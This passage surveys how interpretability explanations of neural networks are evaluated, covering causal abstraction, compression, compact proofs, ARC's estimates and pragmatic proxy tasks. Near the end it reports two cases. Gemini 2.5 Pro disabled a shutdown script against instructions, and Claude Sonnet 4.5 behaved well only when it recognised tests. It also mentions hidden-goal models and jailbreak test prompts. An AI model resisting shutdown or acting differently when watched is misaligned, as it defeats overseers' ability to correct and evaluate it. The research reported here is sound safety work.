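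The one exception was a strange algorithm that copies the first object and then does all the comparing in a single step. It stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, which is chance level on a task with two possible answers. A perfect alignment can exist and still be hard to learn, and further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm.

In the name task, the high-level model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the subject of the second sentence is the first or the second name mentioned. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned the task. With nonlinear maps, IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. On the largest model, an eight-layer map achieved near-perfect IIA throughout training, although the model began to manage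 the task only after about 3,000 steps.

These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights has no procedure for identifying indirect objects, so any explanation that attributes one to it is false, and the high IIA must come from the map.

### Restricting the map or testing it on new cases

Probing had a similar problem. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property from the activations, so its success may reflect the probe rather than the network. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers proposed several ways to trade a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never settled on one.

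The most obvious way to fix causal abstraction is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. But this restriction assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds for the variable we are looking for. If the network stores the variable nonlinearly, a linear map will miss it, but if we allow nonlinear maps, the test may accept anything. This is the dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper. They recommend deciding case by case, and admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even linear maps may partly learn the task.

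A linear map can mislead even in a tiny network. Suppose one neuron holds the total, $a + b + c$, and a second holds $a + b - c$, but only the first affects the output. Half the sum of the two neurons is again $a + b$. Replacing its base value of 3 with 9 from another input changes the activations from (6, 0) to (12, 6), so the output is 12, as predicted. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%. Yet the network has already finished adding, and no later step uses $a + b$.

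Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar circuit for the task with two pairs. One unit holds the result for the first pair, and another already holds the final answer. The result for the second pair exists only as a relation between these two units. By their definition, this circuit implements the obvious algorithm if we allow the necessary redescription, but they accept that we might not want to explain its success that way.

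Another remedy is to test whether the alignment generalises. The map in the proof needs complete information about how the network responds to its activations, which amounts to extreme overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the name task on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low. This is encouraging, but the test data must change something the map could have memorised, because the same kind of map had done very well on unseen sentences that used names from training.

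Geiger and colleagues (2025) respond to the theorem by accepting that, with no limits on the map, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They still find this minimal notion of implementation useful because the map specifies exactly how to control the network as if it were running the algorithm. But they deny that every implementation gives a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to let us predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, and on tasks we can only describe loosely.

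Their example is a child who can say whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If she does this by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should be able to do the same with arrows that point up or down. A map that we contrived to fit shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used only linear maps and found that locating a variable helped predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as a change of currency in a task about whether a price lies between two numbers.

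This response seems right, but it is a large concession. If every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it, learning that a network implements a particular algorithm tells us almost nothing beyond the fact that it solves the task. Nearly all the evidence that the explanation describes the network's own steps must then come from generalisation.

### The dispute over misleading subspaces

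Researchers had already disagreed about whether linear swaps can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a direction can change the output through a route the network doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that copies a number using three hidden units. On input $x$, the units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is zero times the first unit, plus twice the second, plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only the third unit passes the input to the output.

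Suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1. Patching the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction halfway between the first two units also gives 5, because it changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is then 2 × 2 + 1. This patch uses information about the input from the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. A researcher who looked only at the output would think that this direction carries the number.

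Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In the name task, the S-Inhibition Heads send the Name Mover Heads a signal about which of the two names comes first. An MLP lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries the signal, both in this MLP and in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, with values above 100% meaning that the average preference reversed:

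| What they patched | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when Makelov and colleagues remove the disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, with the Name Mover Heads as the "later components". Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions to be common, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in this MLP's hidden layer have no effect on anything later. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

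Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these directions as simply facts about how networks distribute information. Their main technical point is that the check can also reject good directions. In the toy network, they take the direction of the third unit, which everyone agrees is the right one, and remove the part that can't affect the output. Patching along the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

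This number depends on whether we rescale the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues leave it at its reduced length, and the misleading direction then gives 2.6, so it looks better than the right one. If we rescale the vector to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' formula for patching requires, the right direction gives 5 again, but so does the misleading one. We can learn very little from the check in the toy network because the output responds to only one direction. The check should be more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has hundreds of such directions.

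The two groups also disagree about how to score a patch. The direction in the MLP flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 cuts the logit difference by about half without changing the model's answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it can't flip the answer alone.

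They disagree less about GPT-2 itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and found an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after this layer and 4% in the MLP, so both groups think the residual stream carries the signal and the MLP doesn't. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the later conference version of the original paper.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a successful patch shows. As with steering, controlling the output along a direction doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction, and the result with random weights makes it hard to treat a successful patch as enough evidence. Makelov and colleagues concede that their argument also needs an assumption. If we rotate the toy network's hidden layer, the misleading direction can play the third unit's role. In GPT-2, they can call a direction misleading only because they assume that heads and MLPs are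 meaningful parts, whose activations we shouldn't mix freely.

### What a causal test needs in order to discriminate

Passing a causal test supports an explanation only if a wrong explanation would probably fail. For a trained alignment map, the simplest safeguard is to repeat the whole procedure on a network with random weights. If the map does equally well there, its score on the trained network isn't evidence about what that network learned. For a direction, researchers can remove the disconnected part and compare the result with patching the whole component. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers send forward at a given position passes through it.

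Using attention heads in three language models, Quirke (2026) shows in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that swaps also need controls. Five heads in Qwen2.5-7B, for example, seemed to matter for adding and subtracting clock times. Ablating them reduced the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these problems and by at most 0.486 on other kinds. Probes could decode information about the task from the heads. Restoring the most important head's normal activations while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

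Many papers would assign the head a role on this evidence. Quirke then copied the head's activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt to test whether the model would add instead. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but activations from a control prompt that required the same computation raised it by 1.338. The head was carrying something general about the prompt, not an instruction to add, and without the control the experiment would have seemed to confirm the wrong explanation.

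Quirke's results don't rule out that some head carries such an instruction. Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Quirke also tested whether the method could detect a transferable instruction in three small networks trained for this test, and it did so in one.

Another approach compares networks with each other. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) start from the point that a network must align with an algorithm to implement it, but that alignment doesn't guarantee implementation. They test whether two networks work the same way, without first specifying how they work. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other network.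 If there is no consistent difference, the two networks get a score near 1.

They tested this on transformers they programmed by hand to decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count the numbers. They made 100 versions of each algorithm, and every version was at least 96% accurate, so they are hard to tell apart by behaviour. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms.

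On the name task, similarity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. But Sun and Toneva relied on those findings to decide which parts they could safely alter. If the published circuits leave out a part that matters, some of the variants may no longer work the same way as the original. The method also measures similarity by how well a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's, so it could miss a similarity that only a nonlinear map would reveal.

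## Explanation as a short description or a proof

On another view, a good explanation lets us recover a lot about a network from little information or computation. A list of every weight and multiplication is faithful, but it doesn't meet this standard because it is no shorter than the network itself. Researchers measure how economical an explanation is by the number of bits in a description, the length of a proof, or the computation an estimate takes.

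### Understanding as compression

*Understanding as Compression* (Wilkenfeld, 2019) describes a student who memorised an entire logic proof for an exam. If he had forgotten one step, he would have been lost, whereas an experienced logician can rebuild the proof from its main idea and the rules of the system. Wilkenfeld concludes that understanding is a kind of compression. Roughly, one person understands something better than another if she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate representation.

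Compression alone isn't enough for understanding. A zip file is shorter than the original document and can regenerate every word, but nobody can answer a question about the document by reading the zip file. Wilkenfeld's definition excludes zip files because it concerns what a *person* can reconstruct. Noticing that a proof contains a run of similar symbols makes the proof shorter to store, but doesn't help anyone follow the argument.

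Wilkenfeld also argues that short descriptions help us avoid overfitting. A complicated curve can pass through every data point and still predict new ones badly, because it fits the noise as well as the pattern. Similarly, if an explanation of a network has a separate clause for each prompt, it could fit every prompt a researcher tested and no others.

### Counting the bits in a sparse autoencoder

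Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply this idea to SAEs through the principle of minimum description length: among equally accurate explanations, prefer the one that takes the fewest bits to send. Suppose we want to send someone a network's activations. We can send the SAE's dictionary once, and then, for each token, send only which latents are active and how strongly. Over enough tokens, the cost of the dictionary becomes negligible. If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, and each strength takes $B$ bits, the cost per token is at most about

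$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D),$$

where $\log_2 D$ is the number of bits needed to identify one latent. With a very small dictionary, each latent is cheap to identify, but it takes many active latents to reconstruct the activations accurately. With a very large one, few latents are active but each is expensive to identify. The shortest description is usually somewhere in between. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare three ways to describe the activations at one layer of GPT-2, with $B = 7$:

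| Description | Numbers sent | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 768 | None | 768 × 7 = 5,376 |
| A typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 |
| One entry for every possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 |

The paper's figure of 13,993 bits for the last row comes from multiplying two terms that its formula adds. The SAE has the shortest description with either figure, but the margin is much smaller with the corrected one. The comparison also favours the SAE because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions lose nothing.

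If we cared only about sparsity, the last row would win, since only one entry is ever active. A milder version of this problem came up earlier, with the network that represents colour on one axis and shape on another. Suppose the SAE's constant offset stands for a blue egg. The SAE can then use two latents ("red" and "cube") or three ("red cube", "red egg" and "blue cube"). If a latent is either off or on at a fixed strength, and is on with probability $p$, it costs $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits on average. The totals are:

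| Pictures | Latents | Average number active | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types equally common | Two | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| | Three | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| 45% red cubes, 45% blue eggs, 5% each of the others | Two | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| | Three | 0.55 | 1.57 |

Sparsity favours three latents whether colour and shape are independent or strongly correlated. Description length favours two in the first case and three in the second. Switching to three is reasonable if we only want to describe the activations. But the network's next layer reads colour and shape separately in both cases, so the shortest description of the activations doesn't always use the network's own variables. This is Bushnaq and colleagues' objection to relying on activations alone.

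Ayonrinde and colleagues also answer the zip file objection by requiring *independent additivity*, meaning that someone can understand each latent separately and combine the results. A more complicated decoder might compress the activations further, but nobody could keep track of the interactions between thousands of latents.

They tested the approach by training SAEs of different sizes directly on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The narrowest SAEs learned small fragments or points, and the widest learned latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that recur in several digits. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the latents by eye, and the images are much simpler than a language model's activations.

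### From a mechanism to a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) tests an explanation of a network's mechanism by turning it into a proof that the network's accuracy is at least some number. A good explanation should allow a proof that is both short, as approximated by the computation it takes, and tight, meaning that the proved number is close to the real accuracy. Running the network on every input proves the exact accuracy without any understanding of the mechanism, but it takes a lot of computation. Proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work, but the bound is not tight.

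The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. They use a simple mechanism in which the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

Knowing this makes the proof shorter. Gross and colleagues prove that if one of these models gives the right answer on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. They then need to check far fewer cases. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of the mechanism, and ran each one on all 151 models. The "unexplained dimensions" in the table are the free parameters one would still need in order to describe the model's behaviour, if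 the proof's assumptions about its structure are right:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic (work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size) | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof is 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but its bound is much looser. Understanding the model can also improve the bound without lengthening the proof. The researchers knew that some parts of the model barely vary with certain inputs, so they treated those parts as an average plus a small deviation. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

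Proof length and tightness also seem to correlate with how faithful an explanation is. Some of the proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of the number, and these gave tighter bounds for models in which the assumption was closer to true.

### When small errors add up

A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, in effect setting the unexplained parts to whichever values reduce performance the most. When Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for the name task, they instead set the other heads to their average outputs.

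Suppose a hundred unexplained parts each push a logit up or down by 0.01. If the directions are random, the total is typically about 0.1, but if they all line up, it is 1.0. A proof has to allow for 1.0 unless it can show why they don't. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine the head's attention. Each simplification introduced a small error, but the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, so the bound became useless. They suspect there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't compound. That would be a serious problem for compact proofs of large networks, which have many more layers for errors to pass through.

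The researchers also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. They first worked out the mechanism with ordinary interpretability methods, then used the proofs mainly to evaluate it. Some of the proofs confirmed details, for example that the route bypassing the attention head depends very little on the last number in the sequence.

### Estimates that need not be proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and asking what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has been pursuing this approach. Its researchers look for *mechanistic estimates*, also called heuristic explanations, of a network's performance, which they derive by reasoning from its weights. For example, they could treat the hundred errors above as independent and predict a total of about 0.1, at the risk of being wrong. In an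 early example of this work, *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) looked for a way to estimate the probability a model assigns to the right answer when its task is to output the largest of several numbers.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a post from January 2026, treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network does what it was trained to do. The natural alternative is to estimate this by sampling, or running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. Sampling can measure how often a network is right, but it doesn't explain why. ARC conjectures that, with suitable advice about the network, a mechanistic estimate can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

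ARC also uses a stricter test called *surprise accounting*. It counts, in bits, how surprising the facts used in the explanation are, and adds how surprising the network's accuracy remains once we know those facts. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it.

The simplest network that ARC works through has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and says which is the second largest, i.e. the smaller one, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its output depends on the two numbers in a different linear way in each of several regions. ARC's explanation uses these facts:

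- the signs of all 10 parameters, and whether each of four parameters is larger or smaller than 1 in size (14 bits);
- which of two coefficients is larger in each of four regions (4 bits);
- that the two coefficients are equal to within one part in $2^{11}$ in each of two other regions (22 bits).

The error rate follows almost exactly from these facts, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC says this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, but it didn't measure that amount separately. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision.

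Results get worse quickly as the networks grow:

| Parameters | Task | Accuracy | ARC's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Find the second largest of 2 numbers | 99.99% | Full understanding, at much less cost than sampling |
| 32 | Find the second largest of 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling, and "more-or-less" full understanding |
| 432 | Find the second largest of 10 | 95.3% | No estimate that competes with sampling |

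ARC worked out approximately what 5 of the 16 neurons in the 432-parameter network compute (one tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent). It also built a larger network by hand that uses the same idea and is 99% accurate. Many interpretability papers would present this as a partial explanation. ARC considers it incomplete because it doesn't lead to an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy, and has challenged other researchers to find one. People who took up the challenge soon described more of the network's behaviour, but the early accounts they posted didn't yield an adequate estimate either.

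Researchers at ARC have had more success with networks that have random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start with the distribution of the inputs and calculate approximate averages, variances and higher-order statistics for each layer in turn. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods beat sampling at computing budgets that span seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100. They also prove that, at a fixed depth and for small enough errors, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. (The proof covers only networks with polynomial activation functions.)

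Deeper networks are harder. ARC later ran a contest to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who entered, reported in August 2026 that in the first phase, formulas alone did worse than well-designed sampling.

Random networks haven't learned anything, so these results don't explain any learned behaviour, but they show that reasoning from the weights can sometimes beat running the network. This matters for safety because some of the worst failures may be very rare. If a network fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests will probably miss it. Wu and colleagues found that their advantage over sampling grew as the event they were estimating became rarer. According to *Returning to ARC*, a post by ARC's executive director, the organisation wants to use mechanistic explanations to detect and address misalignment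 (roughly, AI systems pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend).

### The explanatory virtues framework

Description length and proofs both reward accuracy and brevity, but we might want other things from an explanation too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that researchers have published incompatible accounts of the same network with no agreed way to choose between them. They propose to choose by *explanatory virtues*, properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

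- **Bayesian.** An explanation should make the observed data probable (*accuracy*), make narrow predictions (*precision*) and be plausible to begin with (its *prior*). It should also account for each observation separately (*descriptiveness* for the data we have, *power* for possible data) and connect different observations (*co-explanation* and *unification*, respectively).
- **Thomas Kuhn.** As well as accuracy and unification, it should have *consistency*, *simplicity* and *fruitfulness*, which is success in predicting new data.
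- **Karl Popper and David Deutsch.** It should be *falsifiable* and *hard to vary*, meaning that we can't change its details without spoiling it. The Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter misses her daughter is easy to vary, since any other grieving god would do as well. The tilt of the Earth's axis is not.
- **Carl Hempel.** It should appeal to general laws, which makes it *nomological*.

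Ayonrinde and Jaburi think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between explanations. They call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability it gives to the data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, this is very close to minimum description length. The first term, with its sign reversed, is the number of bits needed to encode the data given the explanation, and the second is the length of the explanation itself.

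They use the virtues to assess four methods:

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping inputs or activations into clusters | Testable, and simpler than the network | Gives no causal steps |
| SAEs | Accurate and fairly simple, with one dictionary for all activations at a layer | Some latents may hardly affect the output, so they are easy to vary |
| Circuits | Testable by intervention | Little attention to general laws or to parts that several tasks share |
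| Compact proofs | Measure accuracy and simplicity directly, and usually need a causal account to give a useful bound | Nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger models |

Simplicity matters because an explanation can have many other virtues and still be bad. A conspiracy theory often explains and connects every odd fact, but only by adding assumptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi value unification partly because it compresses on a larger scale. Induction heads seem to help with many tasks, so one good account of them could shorten many explanations. By contrast, they compare listing all of a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved.

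Their scores favour compact proofs, which Jaburi also works on. But the scores measure which virtues a method takes into account, not whether the explanations it produces have them. So compact proofs could be the best way to grade an explanation of a large language model even though nobody has yet produced an explanation that would pass.

### What a short explanation leaves open

How short a description is depends on the language we use. Suppose a fifth of the pictures in a dataset show animals and half of those show birds. Encoding each picture with separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" takes 0.94 bits per picture. If we first encode whether the picture shows an animal, and encode whether it is a bird only if it does, we need 0.92 bits for the same information. Wilkenfeld replies that the choice of language doesn't matter much if the language is expressive enough and there is plenty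 of data. This works for a long stream of activations, because translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. It is less convincing for two explanations that are each a paragraph long, since that fixed number could be larger than the difference in length between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that finding the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

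Counting the operations in a proof avoids some of this arbitrariness, but the count also depends on the skill of whoever wrote the proof. A proof could be long because the explanation is poor or because nobody has found a clever way to use the explanation.

The evidence that any of these methods will work on large trained models is weak. ARC argues that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand language models fully should first be able to understand networks with a few hundred parameters. That is a good reason to start with small networks, but it isn't evidence that the methods will scale.

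Finally, a short proof or an accurate estimate may not help anyone understand the model. Gross and colleagues reply that, at least for their small models, shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the mechanism. ARC instead describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability". An estimate could help catch rare failures even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. By Wilkenfeld's standard, though, such an estimate would have the same defect as the zip file.

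## Explanation judged by what people understand and can do with it

Whether someone understands an explanation depends partly on what they already know and what they want to find out. Some researchers accept this and count an explanation as good only if its readers come to understand something. Others judge an explanation by its usefulness, such as for catching a model that is lying. The two standards are related, because being able to do something new is good evidence of understanding. But an explanation can be useful without being understood, since people often use tools they don't understand.

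### What readers bring to an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the best explanation of a network depends on the concepts and assumptions the reader starts with, which makes it *theory-laden*, and on what the reader wants to do with it, which makes it *value-laden*.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use SAEs as their example of theory-ladenness. Every type of SAE builds in assumptions about what a network's features are like, although it can seem to assume nothing because nobody labels its training data. They think researchers can't avoid such assumptions and can only state and check them, because methods that learn from unlabelled data can't separate the underlying variables without assumptions.

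What people find also depends on their tools. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. A person needs a magnet to tell them apart.

Because explanations are value-laden, guaranteeing that a model is safe takes a more precise explanation than steering it roughly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a maxim they call Dmitry's Koan, after the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that one must choose how to measure precision. The choice of measure was part of the dispute over misleading subspaces, where the same patch looked important when judged by its effect on the logit difference but negligible when judged by how often it changed the model's answer.

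Some explanations can still be better than others, even though readers have different purposes. A reader's purpose determines how precise an explanation needs to be, but not whether it is that precise. For example, the share of the logit difference that a circuit keeps on a given set of prompts is the same for every reader, even if it is enough for some and not for others.

### Concepts that people may not have

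If explanations depend on the reader's concepts, a network that uses concepts no reader has would be hard to explain. People could learn some of these concepts with effort and good teaching. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the rest *alien concepts*, and if a network relied heavily on them, nobody could explain it to us.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is a conjecture about how well people can understand an intelligence whose knowledge falls within some limit on complexity. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the intelligence's behaviour, given enough time and good tools. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either form is true, and they leave it to others to define the limit. But they think interpretability depends on the weak form, so a convincing argument against it should make researchers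 reconsider what they work on.

They compare the principle to the idea that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. This gives the principle limited support, because a person could in principle simulate a network without understanding it. GPT-2 small has 124 million weights, so producing one token takes roughly 250 million multiplications and additions. A person doing one per second without rest would finish in about eight years and know the next token, but not why the model chose it. To understand that, people need a shorter account that they can follow, and the comparison doesn't show that one exists.

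Another problem with the weak form is that "most" of a model's behaviour could leave out the part that matters. Someone who understands 99% of what a model does might still not understand the rare circumstances in which it deceives its users.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people can't understand AI using their existing vocabulary. They think humans and machines have different concepts, and that we should invent new words for machine concepts we need to learn and for human concepts we want to teach machines. To show that a new word can work, they trained one that controls the length of a language model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied. These demonstrations show that researchers can add a word to a model's vocabulary and give it a precise meaning. But people already have the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstrations don't show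 that networks contain important concepts that we lack.

The best evidence for such concepts comes from chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's activation space that represent strategic concepts. They kept only concepts that were novel (human games didn't capture them well) and teachable (another network could learn them from examples). Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices in those positions, and tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

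This result counts against the view that people already have every concept a network uses, but it supports explanatory optimism, because the grandmasters seem to have learned something new. The support is limited because the sample was only four people, all among the best chess players in the world. The filter for teachability may also have removed the concepts that were hardest to learn, which are the ones most likely to be alien.

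The researchers judged what the grandmasters had learned by the moves they chose, which tests what people can do after receiving an explanation. Nobody gave the grandmasters a definition of any concept.

### Google DeepMind's case for pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues made usefulness the main test of their work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces that the company's mechanistic interpretability team no longer aims to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now picks problems that bear on whether advanced AI goes well and measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which are objective tasks that researchers can try on today's models in place of a goal they can't test yet. A proxy task is good if success would convince them that they had moved closer to the goal.

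Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. They also had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

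Another possible explanation for the 8% is that the vector also affected concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened but says researchers have to check for it. Checking requires some knowledge of what the vector does, so even in this example the change in the score isn't enough.

The case for proxy tasks rests partly on the team's experience. They spent much of 2024 improving SAEs on reconstruction error and sparsity. Zero error would have been ideal, but nobody knew what a smaller, non-zero error meant for anything they wanted to do. They concluded that they would have learned much more by trying to use SAEs for something.

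A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In one exercise, a team trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Often the task is to predict something, such as which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. DeepMind's researchers recommend predictions that don't use interpretability concepts. They consider "steering with this vector increases blackmail" better evidence than "this latent is causally meaningful and seems to represent awareness of being tested".

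The explanation can come from a model's outputs rather than its internals. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems, even after being told to allow the shutdown. They read the model's chain of thought, which suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutting down came first, the model always complied, and they stopped there because the simplest method had worked.

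DeepMind's post makes two claims. The first is that successful predictions about behaviour are the best evidence that an explanation is right. The second is that interpretability researchers should do useful work whether or not it explains anything. Someone could accept the first claim and still try to understand networks completely. Steering Sonnet 4.5 supports only the second claim. The team itself classifies that work as a use of model internals and not as interpretability, so it would be a mistake to criticise the steering vector as a bad explanation.

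### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Much of the evidence for the pragmatic view comes from comparisons in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests. An ordinary linear probe can use every direction in the activations, so it might pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A probe limited to a few interpretable latents should be less likely to do this.

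They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, using activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. The test included jailbreaks (additions to a prompt that are meant to get around a model's refusals) that didn't appear in the training data. It also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. They found that:

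- ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts;
- a single latent couldn't separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training data;
- about 20 latents together did well on prompts like those in the training data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones;
- further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

A linear probe that used the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations was also significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues give two possible explanations for the failure. The SAE may be bad at learning a concept that the model has. Alternatively, the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case there was none for the SAE to find, and the ordinary probe succeeded by combining many concepts. The result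 is therefore much better evidence about which tool to use than about what features the model has.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes under difficult conditions. The probes beat other methods on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of other methods didn't consistently improve the results. SAEs also seemed good at finding accidental patterns and mistakes in datasets, but the researchers achieved similar results with simple alternatives. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe repeatedly seeing an apparent advantage for SAEs that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

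The AxBench benchmark, also from 2025, compared methods for steering models and for detecting concepts in text. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered models best. For detection, the difference between the average activations on text with the concept and text without it worked very well. SAEs weren't competitive at either task. Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov later found that SAEs steer much better if researchers choose latents by their effect on the output instead of by the inputs that activate them. Some of the poor performance therefore came from how researchers picked the latents.

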